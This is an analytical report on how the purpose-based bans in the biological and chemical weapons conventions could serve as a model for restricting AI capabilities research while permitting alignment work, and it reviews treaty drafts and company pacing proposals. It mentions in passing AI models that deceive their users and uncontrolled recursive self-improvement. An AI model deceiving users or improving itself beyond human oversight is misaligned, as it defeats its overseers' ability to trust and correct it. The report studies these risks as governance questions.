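# The general purpose criterion of the chemical and biological weapons conventions as a model for banning AI research

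## Why the weapons conventions ban purposes and not substances

Two disarmament treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), use the general purpose criterion to separate weapons from ordinary materials. The criterion forbids germs, toxins and toxic chemicals unless the holder has them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. States concluded the CWC in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997.

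Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and the chemical industry uses it in bulk. In April 1915 the German army released it at Ypres, in the first chlorine attack of the First World War. Under the CWC, whether chlorine is lawful depends on its intended purpose. A cylinder kept for treating water is lawful, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to open it upwind of enemy soldiers.

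### The wording of the two articles

Article I of the BWC, reproduced on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*, commits states "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain agents. "Never in any circumstances" means that the duty holds even if an enemy breaks the rule first. The article covers activities from development to keeping old stock, but it does not list research.

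The article describes the agents as "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" and lists no diseases. The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" includes toxins that chemists synthesise as well as those that living organisms make. The article bans these agents only when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, and it names two such purposes, prophylactic (preventing disease) and protective. The international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion and notes that it takes the place of a full definition of a weapons-grade agent.

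The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sets out its general purpose criterion in Article II.1(a). The text is published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention. The article's definition of chemical weapons begins with "toxic chemicals and their precursors". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes", and a precursor is a chemical that takes part in making one. This covers chlorine and many other chemicals that suppliers ordinarily sell. Most of them are then excluded by the exception "where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", which include industry, research and protection against chemical weapons. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent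 with such purposes", a condition that an outsider can check against the chemicals actually in storage.

Under the CWC, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the exception applies, so the holder needs a permitted purpose from the start, and a newly discovered poison falls under the rule on the day of its discovery. The BWC's test is whether a stock has a justification, while the CWC's is what the holder intends, with types and quantities as a check on that intent.

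Both articles use a design test for hardware, instead of the purpose test they use for materials. The CWC's definition of chemical weapons also includes munitions and devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" through the toxic chemicals that the first clause covers, and the BWC has a parallel clause on weapons and means of delivery. A shell built to scatter nerve agent has no industrial use, so the drafters could ban it by describing the object. They needed the purpose test for materials that do have industrial uses.

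### How the device arose

The drafters of the 1970s inherited the idea of banning purposes instead of substances. It came out of about a decade of failed attempts, after the First World War, to control poison gas by other means.

The first attempts to ban chemical weapons ran into difficulties over research and the chemical industry. In 1920, a commission of military officers advised the League of Nations that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question (Jean Pascal Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). Two years later, at a naval conference in Washington, a subcommittee on gas agreed that "research which may discover additional warfare gases cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised". It also thought that growing peacetime use made it impossible to restrict the manufacture of any particular gas. The American delegation disregarded its own experts and secured a treaty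 article against the use of gas in war, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines and refused to ratify it.

The question came up again in May 1925, at a League conference in Geneva on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". This wording already defined the banned gases by their purpose, but nobody had worked out how customs officers would apply it. Burton told the delegates that they would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for legitimate industry.

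Delegates to the 1925 conference that produced the Geneva Protocol considered banning exports of materials for chemical warfare, but they could not separate these from materials with peaceful uses. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reproduces the statement of General de Marinis, the Italian rapporteur of the conference's military committee, who told delegates that "all the materials required for chemical warfare are in everyday use in peace industries". He relied on scientists whom the League had consulted. André Mayer of the Collège de France saw very little difference between making pharmaceuticals and making the poisons used in the First World War. Enrique Zanetti of Columbia University warned that chemical factories could switch to war production almost overnight. Delegates also objected on political grounds that an export ban would leave countries with a chemical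 industry free to arm themselves while cutting off everyone else.

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous gases and, at Poland's insistence, of bacteriological methods, but it left states free to develop, make and stockpile such weapons. Many governments also reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind.

The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 addressed that gap. In May a special committee of fourteen states concluded, in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), that chemical substances are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". The committee declined to list substances by composition because it wanted a definition that would also cover those "which might be discovered subsequently". Under its definition, a substance could come under the ban if it had harmful effects on living creatures. The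 committee also declined to grade gases by how harmful they were, partly because the grading would need constant updating. It limited the ban to use "for the purpose of injuring an adversary", so disinfectants and medicines were not affected.

Zanders (2015), in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, finds the foundations of the general purpose criterion in this report. That seems right about the definition, but the committee was still writing about use in war. The Soviet delegation complained at the time that peacetime preparation was what should be forbidden.

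The committee, now down to ten states, turned to preparation that autumn. Its December answer, the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), is in some ways the more interesting document, because it shows experts trying one kind of ban after another:

- A ban on substances with no use outside war was possible. The committee could name a few, mustard gas among them, so de Marinis's "all" in 1925 had been a little too strong. But manufacturers could make mustard gas quickly from ingredients in ordinary commerce, and any list would soon need amending, either because ordinary research had turned up new poisons or because someone had found a peaceful use for an old one.
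- A ban on substances with both peaceful and military uses was not practicable. It would either fail or do irreparable damage to the chemical industry.
- A ban on intention alone, with manufacture and stocks left free, ran into the problem of evidence. A government might promote arsenic compounds because it had tropical diseases to fight. In doing so it would also gain the capacity to make poison gas, and the committee could not see how anyone would prove which of the two it was after. It concluded that the intention was "not susceptible of proof".

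The committee insisted that a ban should not hinder chemical and pharmacological research. It also wanted a ban to allow work on protection, since a country without defences would be a more tempting target for a violator. The committee supplied most of the parts of the purpose test but did not expect anyone to be able to police it. Its members wrote that a prohibition on preparing for chemical warfare would have little practical effect.

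In March 1933, Britain proposed a treaty that combined a test of purpose, limits on quantity and an exception for defence. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) divided substances into two classes. States would have been forbidden to make or possess substances suited only to chemical warfare, except in the quantities needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. Governments would have had to declare the quantities they needed for protective experiments. Substances that also had peaceful uses would have been illegal only where the holder had "intent to use them in violation of the prohibition". The conference ended without a treaty, and the draft was never adopted.

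After the Second World War, negotiators tried for years to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, which became an obstacle to agreement. In 1971 they agreed to take biological weapons first. That August, the Soviet Union and its allies introduced a draft and the United States introduced a separate but identical one. The UN General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none. The BWC dropped the British draft's two classes and applied a single purpose test to every biological agent and toxin, but it included no system of inspection. It also obliged its members to continue negotiating about chemical weapons. Those negotiations took another two decades and led to the CWC of 1993, which copied the BWC's purpose test.

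### Perry Robinson's two reasons

*Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex* gives the clearest short account of why the negotiators chose to ban purposes and not substances. Julian Perry Robinson wrote it around 2000 for a British parliamentary inquiry into weapons of mass destruction. He had trained in chemistry and law and had studied chemical and biological arms control since the 1960s.

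His first reason is that many of the relevant chemicals are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Negotiators could not ban them without banning the medicine and industry that depend on them, so they banned certain applications. His second reason is that scientific advances would make a closed list outdated. A treaty that named its substances would have "locked the control regime into the technology of its birth-time", and a state could have evaded it with a compound that nobody had thought to list.

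A treaty that banned a list of substances would forbid far too much if the list included chlorine, and too little if it omitted a nerve agent developed in the next decade. The League's experts already knew both problems, having met the first in 1925 and the second in 1932.

Perry Robinson concluded that the CWC prohibits "particular purposes to which chemicals may be put", rather than chemical weapons as such. This is accurate for the chemicals but goes slightly too far for the convention as a whole, because some clauses ban munitions by their design. His argument explains why a list cannot define what the treaty forbids, but it leaves open whether anyone can tell a permitted purpose from a forbidden one, which the 1932 committee had despaired of doing.

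Zanders (1996), in *The CWC in the Context of the 1925 Geneva Debates*, gives part of the explanation. In 1925 officials would have had to judge how dangerous each chemical was in itself, and they had no way to do so. Once a treaty outlaws chemical warfare and all preparation for it, officials can ask an easier question, whether an activity is of a permitted kind. On this view, the purpose test depends on prior agreement about which purpose is forbidden. The Geneva Protocol supplied that agreement for chemical and biological warfare decades before anyone had to apply the test to a factory.

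Zanders has also suggested that the general purpose criterion could apply to nuclear weapons. The version he sketched in his 2015 lecture would prohibit all uranium enrichment except for permitted purposes, so that diplomats could stop haggling over numbers of centrifuges. He attached the same condition, that a ban on use has to come first.

### The same question about AI research

People who work on artificial intelligence commonly distinguish alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, from capabilities research, which is meant to make the systems able to do more or cheaper to build. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt capabilities research and let alignment research continue. They fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control, and they think a halt would be most useful if someone used the time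 to learn how to control such systems. A ban on all AI research would stop that work too.

AI systems now do part of this research themselves, writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. A company can use the same system, chips and staff to look for dangerous behaviour in a model and to find a cheaper way of training its successor. Success at the second task produces a system that is better at the next round of research, so a ban may fall further behind with each month of delay. But banning these systems outright would also remove what may be the fastest way to do alignment research.

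Proposals for AI treaties have borrowed from the CWC's institutions and inspections. Applying its purpose test to AI research appears to have no published precedent, so the analogy here is built from the treaty texts and their history. In its strongest form, the analogy is that chips, training code and AI systems that do research are like chlorine, because both permitted and prohibited work need them. A list of forbidden techniques would fail in both of the ways Perry Robinson identified. It would ban methods that alignment researchers need, and the field would develop new techniques that the list didn't cover, probably faster than chemistry ever did. The definitions of alignment and capabilities research also depend on what the work is meant to do, which is what the general purpose criterion tests.

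The need to allow work on protection is another reason to ban purposes rather than substances. The League's committee accepted in 1932 that testing gas masks requires poison gas, and that field trials need more of it than laboratory trials. It added that even the larger amounts were extremely small compared with what an attack would take. Alignment researchers similarly need capable models to study. If they need far less computation than developers building stronger models, the amount of computation could help distinguish the two groups, as the amount of poison helps distinguish protective work from preparation for an attack.

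A clause modeled on the CWC's would forbid AI research unless the researchers intend it for alignment or another permitted purpose, and the types of experiment and amounts of computation are consistent with that purpose. It would not need a list of banned algorithms, and it would cover methods not yet invented.

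## What proposed bans on AI research forbid

Most proposed restrictions on AI research would apply regardless of the researcher's purpose. They single out research by its subject, its likely effect, or how capable the models involved are.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI). The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its drafters acknowledge in the introduction that they are "not well-versed in international law". The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a revision published in November 2025. Both define ASI as an AI system that could plan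 and carry out the destruction of humanity. Both would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model, and Article VIII of each would also restrict research.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a cap on computation would fail without it. As methods improve, the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, the most the draft allows, would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft leaves training runs that small unmonitored. A single invention can also bring years of this reduction at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

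### Article VIII in its two versions

Article VIII first defines restricted research. A Research Controls division in a new international body then classes each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or banned ("prohibited" in the November text). Governments may not conduct, fund, teach, publish or host banned research, and they must stop anyone in their territory from conducting it. The versions differ mainly in how much research the definition covers.

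| Kind of research | First draft | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier (most advanced) models that would raise capabilities or efficiency | Improvements that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed |
| Training spread over many sites | All such methods, and methods optimised for widely available hardware | Methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities, or that developers have "specifically optimized to evade" the computing limits |
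| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Advances in fabrication; better or more efficient designs | The same |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No express permission | Permitted and encouraged, if the work does not advance general capabilities |

The first draft uses a test of subject in places. It covers anyone working on an AI paradigm other than machine learning, even if the work leads nowhere. For training methods it uses a test of effect, which covers anything that would improve "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" and therefore almost all useful work on training. The November text keeps the effect test for training methods but sets a much higher threshold, and it adds the explicit permission for applied work.

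One phrase in the November text, which restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits, works much like the CWC's design test for munitions. In both cases an official could examine the method or munition itself and judge what its makers built it to do.

The narrower wording fits badly with the argument for a research ban, because ten efficiency gains of about 12 percent each would multiply to a threefold gain without any one of them being dramatic. The November text has "improvements" in the plural, which may allow officials to combine small gains, but it includes no rule for doing so. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". That is close to the first draft's test but much broader than the article's wording.

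Elsewhere they describe the target as research "aimed at this goal", meaning ASI. A clause with that wording would be a purpose test, but Article VIII doesn't contain one. Both drafts do, however, presume an aim for anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation.

An effect test also requires someone to predict effects. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but they chose limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Article VIII depends on predicting where a line of research will lead, which seems at least as hard.

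Article VIII lets the Research Controls division revise the categories of restricted research as conditions change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the agency may change them immediately, for up to thirty days, before the Executive Council has to approve. This partly meets Perry Robinson's objection to closed lists, since officials could add a new method as soon as they learned of it, but the general purpose criterion would cover the method from the start. Article VIII would also make it harder for researchers to plan, because a project could become illegal partway through even if they hadn't changed what they were doing or why.

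### Where alignment research stands

Neither version of Article VIII exempts alignment research. The first draft mentions alignment only in its budget clause, which lets member states fund safety research, including alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The November text drops that option, and its Articles I to IX, which contain the limits on training, chips and research, make no exception for alignment.

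Both drafts would still allow alignment research if it had none of the restricted effects. Under Article VIII, an AI researcher needs no justification unless the work falls into a restricted category, and a good purpose does not exempt work that does. The CWC does the reverse, requiring a permitted purpose from the start.

How much alignment work this would restrict depends on what the researchers do. The first draft's rule on training covers methods that change a model's parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Its definition excludes prompting and other techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, so the rule seems to allow studying a finished model. It would probably restrict a new technique for training a model to behave better, because the definition includes data curation, reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training (the further training that follows a model's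 initial training), and a model that follows instructions more reliably is usually more useful. The November text would restrict such a technique only if it also greatly improved general capabilities or greatly reduced the computation needed.

Article IV, on training, comes closest to an exception. In both versions the agency may authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. The carve-outs can allow training runs above the usual limit. In the first draft, a carve-out requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member Executive Council. In the November text, the agency grants it, but the United States and China, the council's first members, can each veto it.

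The carve-outs would protect research less than a permitted purpose would. They relax the limits on training, but Article IV does not legalize any method that Article VIII forbids. They also require officials' approval, case by case or class by class, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a waterworks keep chlorine without international approval. Safety evaluation is also only one part of the field. It can reveal that a model deceives its users, but researchers then have to find a way to train models that don't.

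The omission is odd because both drafts rely on somebody eventually solving the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the restrictions until, among other conditions, the field has a "years-long track record" of solving such problems. Perhaps they assumed alignment research would be legal and saw no need to say so. That would be reasonable if alignment and capabilities research rarely overlapped, but their first draft covers post-training, where much alignment work takes place.

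They also expect less from AI systems as alignment researchers than many people at the AI companies do. They call a plan to automate the work "an irresponsible gamble" because the first systems able to attempt it might not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. If they are right, a halt on building stronger models does little harm to alignment research. Anyone who thinks such systems offer the fastest route to a solution will think the missing exception does much more harm.

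Scher and colleagues judged that the models available when they wrote did not seem able to advance AI research substantially just by running. Their proposed agreement therefore concentrates on training and lets people keep using existing models. They added that AI systems able to automate much of AI development would also call for controls on use, which would be more invasive. Such controls matter more now that AI systems do part of the research. A limit on training can't separate a model's alignment work from its capabilities work, because the model does both after it has been trained.

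### Nuclear secrecy as a precedent

Scher and colleagues turn first to American nuclear law for their restrictions on research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. People call this doctrine "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as someone works out the data, even in a private laboratory with no government contract. Officials do not have to classify each document. The Atomic Energy Commission could release data if it decided that publication would not harm defence and security.

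Like the CWC's rule, the doctrine restricts a whole field from the start and exempts particular items. Under the CWC, the holder's own purpose can exempt a chemical. But the doctrine restricts ideas by subject, and only the commission could exempt a physicist's new idea about fissionable material. It would consider what publication might do, whatever the physicist intended.

The 1946 Act also shows how such a test can hinder peaceful work. It restricted data on nuclear power in the same sentence as data on bombs. A second Act, in 1954, had to allow private companies some of the restricted data so that a civilian nuclear industry could exist. The League's chemists had warned of the same problem in 1932.

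In 1979, the US government went to court under the doctrine to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article that revealed the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine had no interest in building a weapon, but that made no difference under the doctrine. The government later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the constitutional protection of speech.

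Article VIII is milder than this, since AI research stays unrestricted until it enters a restricted category. Scher and colleagues mostly want to copy the office that runs the nuclear system. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration decides from day to day what counts as restricted nuclear data. They would give the Research Controls division the same job for AI, and have national agencies keep in touch with researchers whose work comes close to a restricted category.

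None of their other precedents depends on the researcher's purpose either. Until 1996 the American government classed cryptographic techniques as a "defense article" and used its arms-export rules to restrict private companies from developing and using them. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors to disclose or even use inventions with implications for national security. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 adopted voluntary guidelines against certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The biologists came closest to what Article VIII needs, because they could name the dangerous experiments in advance and rule them out while the rest of their field carried on.

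In discussing laser weapons, Scher and colleagues give a good reason for not relying on purpose. An international protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They point out that this wording would not stop anyone from making such a device by accident, and they want an agreement that prevents accidental superintelligence too. A purpose test has the same weakness. This mattered little for the CWC, whose drafters could leave leaks and spills to other laws. But on MIRI's view, a sufficiently capable AI system could do the harm itself, whatever its makers wanted, so the objection would hold even if every researcher were honest.

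### Limits on using AI to improve AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has adopted a restriction that does depend on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

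As a first step, Anthropic will observe a waiting period, which it describes as an experiment. It promises that for the first 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

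The words "aimed at" make this a purpose test. The terms restrict only capabilities research, so they need no exemption for safety research and do not mention it. From the first day, Anthropic's staff may use the new model to look for flaws in its alignment or to draft a contract. The rule also applies only to the newest model, so capabilities research can continue with older ones.

Anthropic's rule forbids a single purpose, whereas the CWC forbids everything outside its permitted purposes. The difference would matter for work with mixed aims. Suppose a team uses the new model to write a faster experiment-running tool for both alignment and capabilities researchers. Under a clause like the CWC's, the team would have to identify a permitted purpose that covered the work. Under Anthropic's rule, the team may go ahead unless someone concludes that the tool was for improving capabilities. The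 terms Häggström quotes also have no equivalent of the types-and-quantities test.

For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase. He also proposes a differently worded restriction, under which companies could not use the new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". This could mean work meant to enhance capabilities or work that actually does so. On the second reading, a safety team that used the model to develop a better training method would break the rule without intending to. A legislature that wanted a purpose test would do better to use the wording Anthropic chose for itself.

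Critics have focused on the length of the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Häggström calculates that 14-day waits for six more generations of models would total 84 days, and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. Neither argues that the company restricts the wrong thing, and Lifland calls waiting periods promising.

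*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, is the proposal closest in structure to the general purpose criterion. It would stop developers from using a new version of a model internally "for purposes beyond safety testing" until a fixed number of days after they had registered it with an auditor. The period would start at ten days and might rise to ninety. Like the CWC, the rule forbids everything except what falls under a permitted purpose. An auditor could also release a named version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as when a developer needs a corrected model to counter a harmful one.

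A developer could test whether the new model was safe but apparently could not use it for alignment research in general. The developer could, however, spend the whole wait making the model more capable, because further training of the same model does not count as using it. annawang accepts this because a block on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and because methods would keep improving while training was paused. The rule would restrict uses by purpose only for models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

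Other proposals from the same debate do not use a purpose test. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier may conduct or assist AI research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research, partly so that outsiders could see the capabilities of the systems doing the research. An inspector could apply either rule from records of when a company trained or released a model, without knowing what anyone was using it for. The drawback is that alignment researchers would also have to work with older models.

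Lifland also favours caps on the computation that companies devote to AI research, which would limit how much research they do. Amodei has put more weight on capability. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the November essay calls for blocking models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. Under that approach, a company could pursue any research until its model became too capable for its safeguards. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but expects disputes over each decision, since nobody can yet measure the risks well.

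### What the AI drafts take from the CWC

The MIRI drafts do use the CWC as a model, mostly for institutions and inspections. Scher and colleagues base their challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, on the CWC's. States that joined the CWC must declare their chemical weapons production facilities, and have declared 97 so far. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for making governments declare where their AI chips are. They also cite the CWC's ban on transferring chemical weapons to support export controls on chips, and a 1998 American law that applied the convention to companies in the United States as an example of how a government can bind its own industry to a treaty. The agency in the first draft would have a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, almost the same names as the OPCW's bodies.

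Neither draft adapts the CWC's purpose test to AI research. A footnote in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the CWC as a prohibition on chemical weapons and their precursors "with some narrow exemptions". That summary is fair for a reader interested in inspections, but the purposes the CWC permits are not narrow.

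## The list of permitted purposes

Article II.9 of the CWC, in the text that the OPCW publishes, sorts the permitted purposes into four groups:

- "Industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes". These cover the waterworks' chlorine and nearly everything else that chemists do.
- Protective purposes, which must be "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. A defence laboratory may make a little nerve agent to test a gas mask.
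- Military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on poisoning anyone as a method of warfare. Many compounds in high explosives are toxic, as Issues in Science and Technology's *"Nonlethal" Chemical Weapons* points out, but their toxicity has nothing to do with how they work.
- Law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes". Police may use tear gas.

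The BWC defines its permitted purposes in one phrase, "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and has no separate exceptions for armies or police. Edwards, Novossiolova and colleagues (2022) note in *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* that toxins such as ricin fall under both conventions. A police force that wanted to use a toxin would therefore also have to argue that policing is a peaceful purpose under the BWC.

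Both lists include the words "other peaceful purposes", so states don't have to amend the treaties when scientists discover a new peaceful use, such as using an old poison to make batteries. The phrase also makes the CWC's list much broader than it looks. "Peaceful" is roughly the opposite of what the convention bans, so the list permits almost any use of a chemical except as a weapon.

The list works well when the setting makes the purpose obvious. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas against Ukrainian troops, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Laboratories approved by the OPCW had found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a trench where Ukraine said a Russian drone had dropped a grenade. Russia denies using illegal munitions. Police may lawfully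 fire the same gas at rioters, but dropping it into a front-line trench would clearly not be riot control.

### The law-enforcement exception

The CWC does not define law enforcement. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement extends beyond riot control, and "domestic" limits only riot control. The convention does define riot control agents, as chemicals outside its schedules (three lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection) whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But Article II.9 does not limit the police to those agents.

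In 1996, before the convention entered into force, Lord Kennet, a member of the UK House of Lords, asked in a parliamentary question who would distinguish chemicals made for riot control from prohibited weapons, and whether international peacekeeping was a permitted purpose.

The hard case began on 23 October 2002, when armed Chechen separatists took 979 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Three days later, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into the building and stormed it. *Fentanyl and its derivatives* attributes 125 of the 130 hostage deaths to the aerosol. Russia's health minister soon admitted that it contained derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, but did not name them. A British defence laboratory confirmed in 2012 that they were carfentanil and remifentanil.

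*The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* recounts that Russian officials argued the compounds were not lethal and that the CWC therefore did not prohibit them. That argument fails because the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical includes anything that causes temporary incapacitation. Russia had a better argument under the law-enforcement exception, since freeing hostages is police work on almost any understanding of the term, and the purpose seems to have been sincere. It remained unclear whether a sincere permitted purpose makes every chemical lawful.

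The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would limit police to riot control agents, relying partly on law outside the CWC. Two drug treaties restrict some of the likely chemicals to "medical and scientific purposes", and the ICRC (2012) concluded that, together with human rights law, they leave "little room, if any" for police to use such drugs as weapons. The lawyer David Fidler also concluded that the room is very limited, and restated this view in 2013 (Fidler, *Toxic Chemicals as Law Enforcement Weapons*). Neither could point to a sentence in the CWC that settled the matter. The CWC's exception for law enforcement does not name the chemicals or quantities that suit police work, and Arms Control Law (2012) reported that member states had not clarified it at two review conferences.

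Russia, by contrast, told the other members in 2018 that the convention did not regulate police use of these aerosols at all. Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) also argued that no treaty defines "law enforcement purposes", so each state may define them for itself.

If each state defines the exception, the ban covers only what that state is willing to give up. The US State Department said it had long suspected some countries of hiding offensive work behind the police exemption, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* describes a further worry that the line between policing, counterinsurgency and low-level war may blur where fighters mix with civilians. The Russian paper points out that researchers in the United States, at Pennsylvania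 State University, had also reviewed sedatives, anaesthetics and other drugs in 2000 as possible "calmatives" for non-lethal weapons.

The CWC's members settled part of the dispute on 1 December 2021, by 85 votes to 10. In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), they decided that using these chemicals as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that the chemicals can have a very low safety margin in aerosol form. They spread unevenly, people respond to them differently, and police need them to act fast. The members still accepted law enforcement as a permitted purpose but ruled out this method, and they asked the advisers to keep the science under review.

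Russia complained that the decision named no chemicals. TASS reported its envoy as saying that about 10,000 substances might be affected, many of them used in farming and medicine. The concern about medicine is weak, because the decision expressly leaves the other permitted purposes alone, so hospitals may use anaesthetics as before. Supporters of the decision share Russia's stronger objection, the lack of a definition. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, call the decision a significant advance but note that it does not define the chemicals it covers. The decision also leaves out gases, dart guns and drugs that act outside the central nervous system.

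Russia, whose actions had prompted the decision, had also argued that such a change needed a formal amendment, which each state would have to ratify. Two days before the vote, it joined China, Iran and Syria in declaring that the decision exceeded the OPCW's powers and could have no legal effect. The members had taken nineteen years to exclude one way of using one class of drug.

### A specimen clause for AI research

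The clause below is original to this report and adapts the CWC's definition of chemical weapons and its list of permitted purposes to AI research.

> 1. No one may carry out AI research unless they intend it for a permitted purpose and the types of experiment and amounts of computation are consistent with that purpose.
>
> 2. The permitted purposes are:
>
> (a) applying existing AI systems in medicine, industry or any other peaceful field except AI research;
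>
> (b) protective purposes, meaning those directly related to making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, or to protecting people from systems that do not;
>
> (c) other purposes that do not include making AI systems more capable or cheaper to build.
>
> 3. "AI research" means developing or testing methods of designing, training, modifying or running AI systems.

The AI clause can't copy the CWC's first group of permitted purposes. The CWC permits "industrial" and "research" purposes by name because neither is warfare. But capabilities research is both industry and research, and a company that trains a stronger chatbot has a peaceful purpose. The word "peaceful" therefore doesn't distinguish an alignment team from a capabilities team, and an AI clause that permitted "research and other peaceful purposes" would permit everything the ban was meant to stop.

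Purpose (a) therefore excludes AI research. Without that exclusion, a company could say that a model designing its own successor was just an existing system being used in another field of science. Purpose (c) resembles the CWC's third group, which also describes permitted work by what it must not involve. Purpose (c) would cover a linguist who trains a small model to study how children might learn grammar.

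The specimen has no equivalent of the law-enforcement exception. Governments would probably want an exception for national security, but the long dispute over police chemicals is a good reason to refuse it or at least define it.

Suppose a team builds an interpretability tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs that the model is deceiving its user. The purpose is protective, so (b) permits it. If another team builds the same tool to find out which training data taught the model most, so that the next model needs less data, the clause forbids it because the aim is to make AI cheaper to build. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine in the same way, permitting it for water treatment but forbidding it as a weapon.

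Training on human feedback is harder to classify. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) includes this among the methods of preventing harm from AI. Developers can use it for a protective purpose, such as stopping a model from explaining how to build bombs, or to improve a product by making an assistant more helpful. Most companies want both from the same training run.

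As drafted, (b) would permit a whole run if it had one protective purpose, even if the company also hoped to raise the model's capabilities. A stricter clause could require the protective purpose to be the only one, but that would end much of the alignment work at companies, because they also need something to sell. Requiring it to be the main purpose seems the least bad option, although it would lead to disputes about nearly every run.

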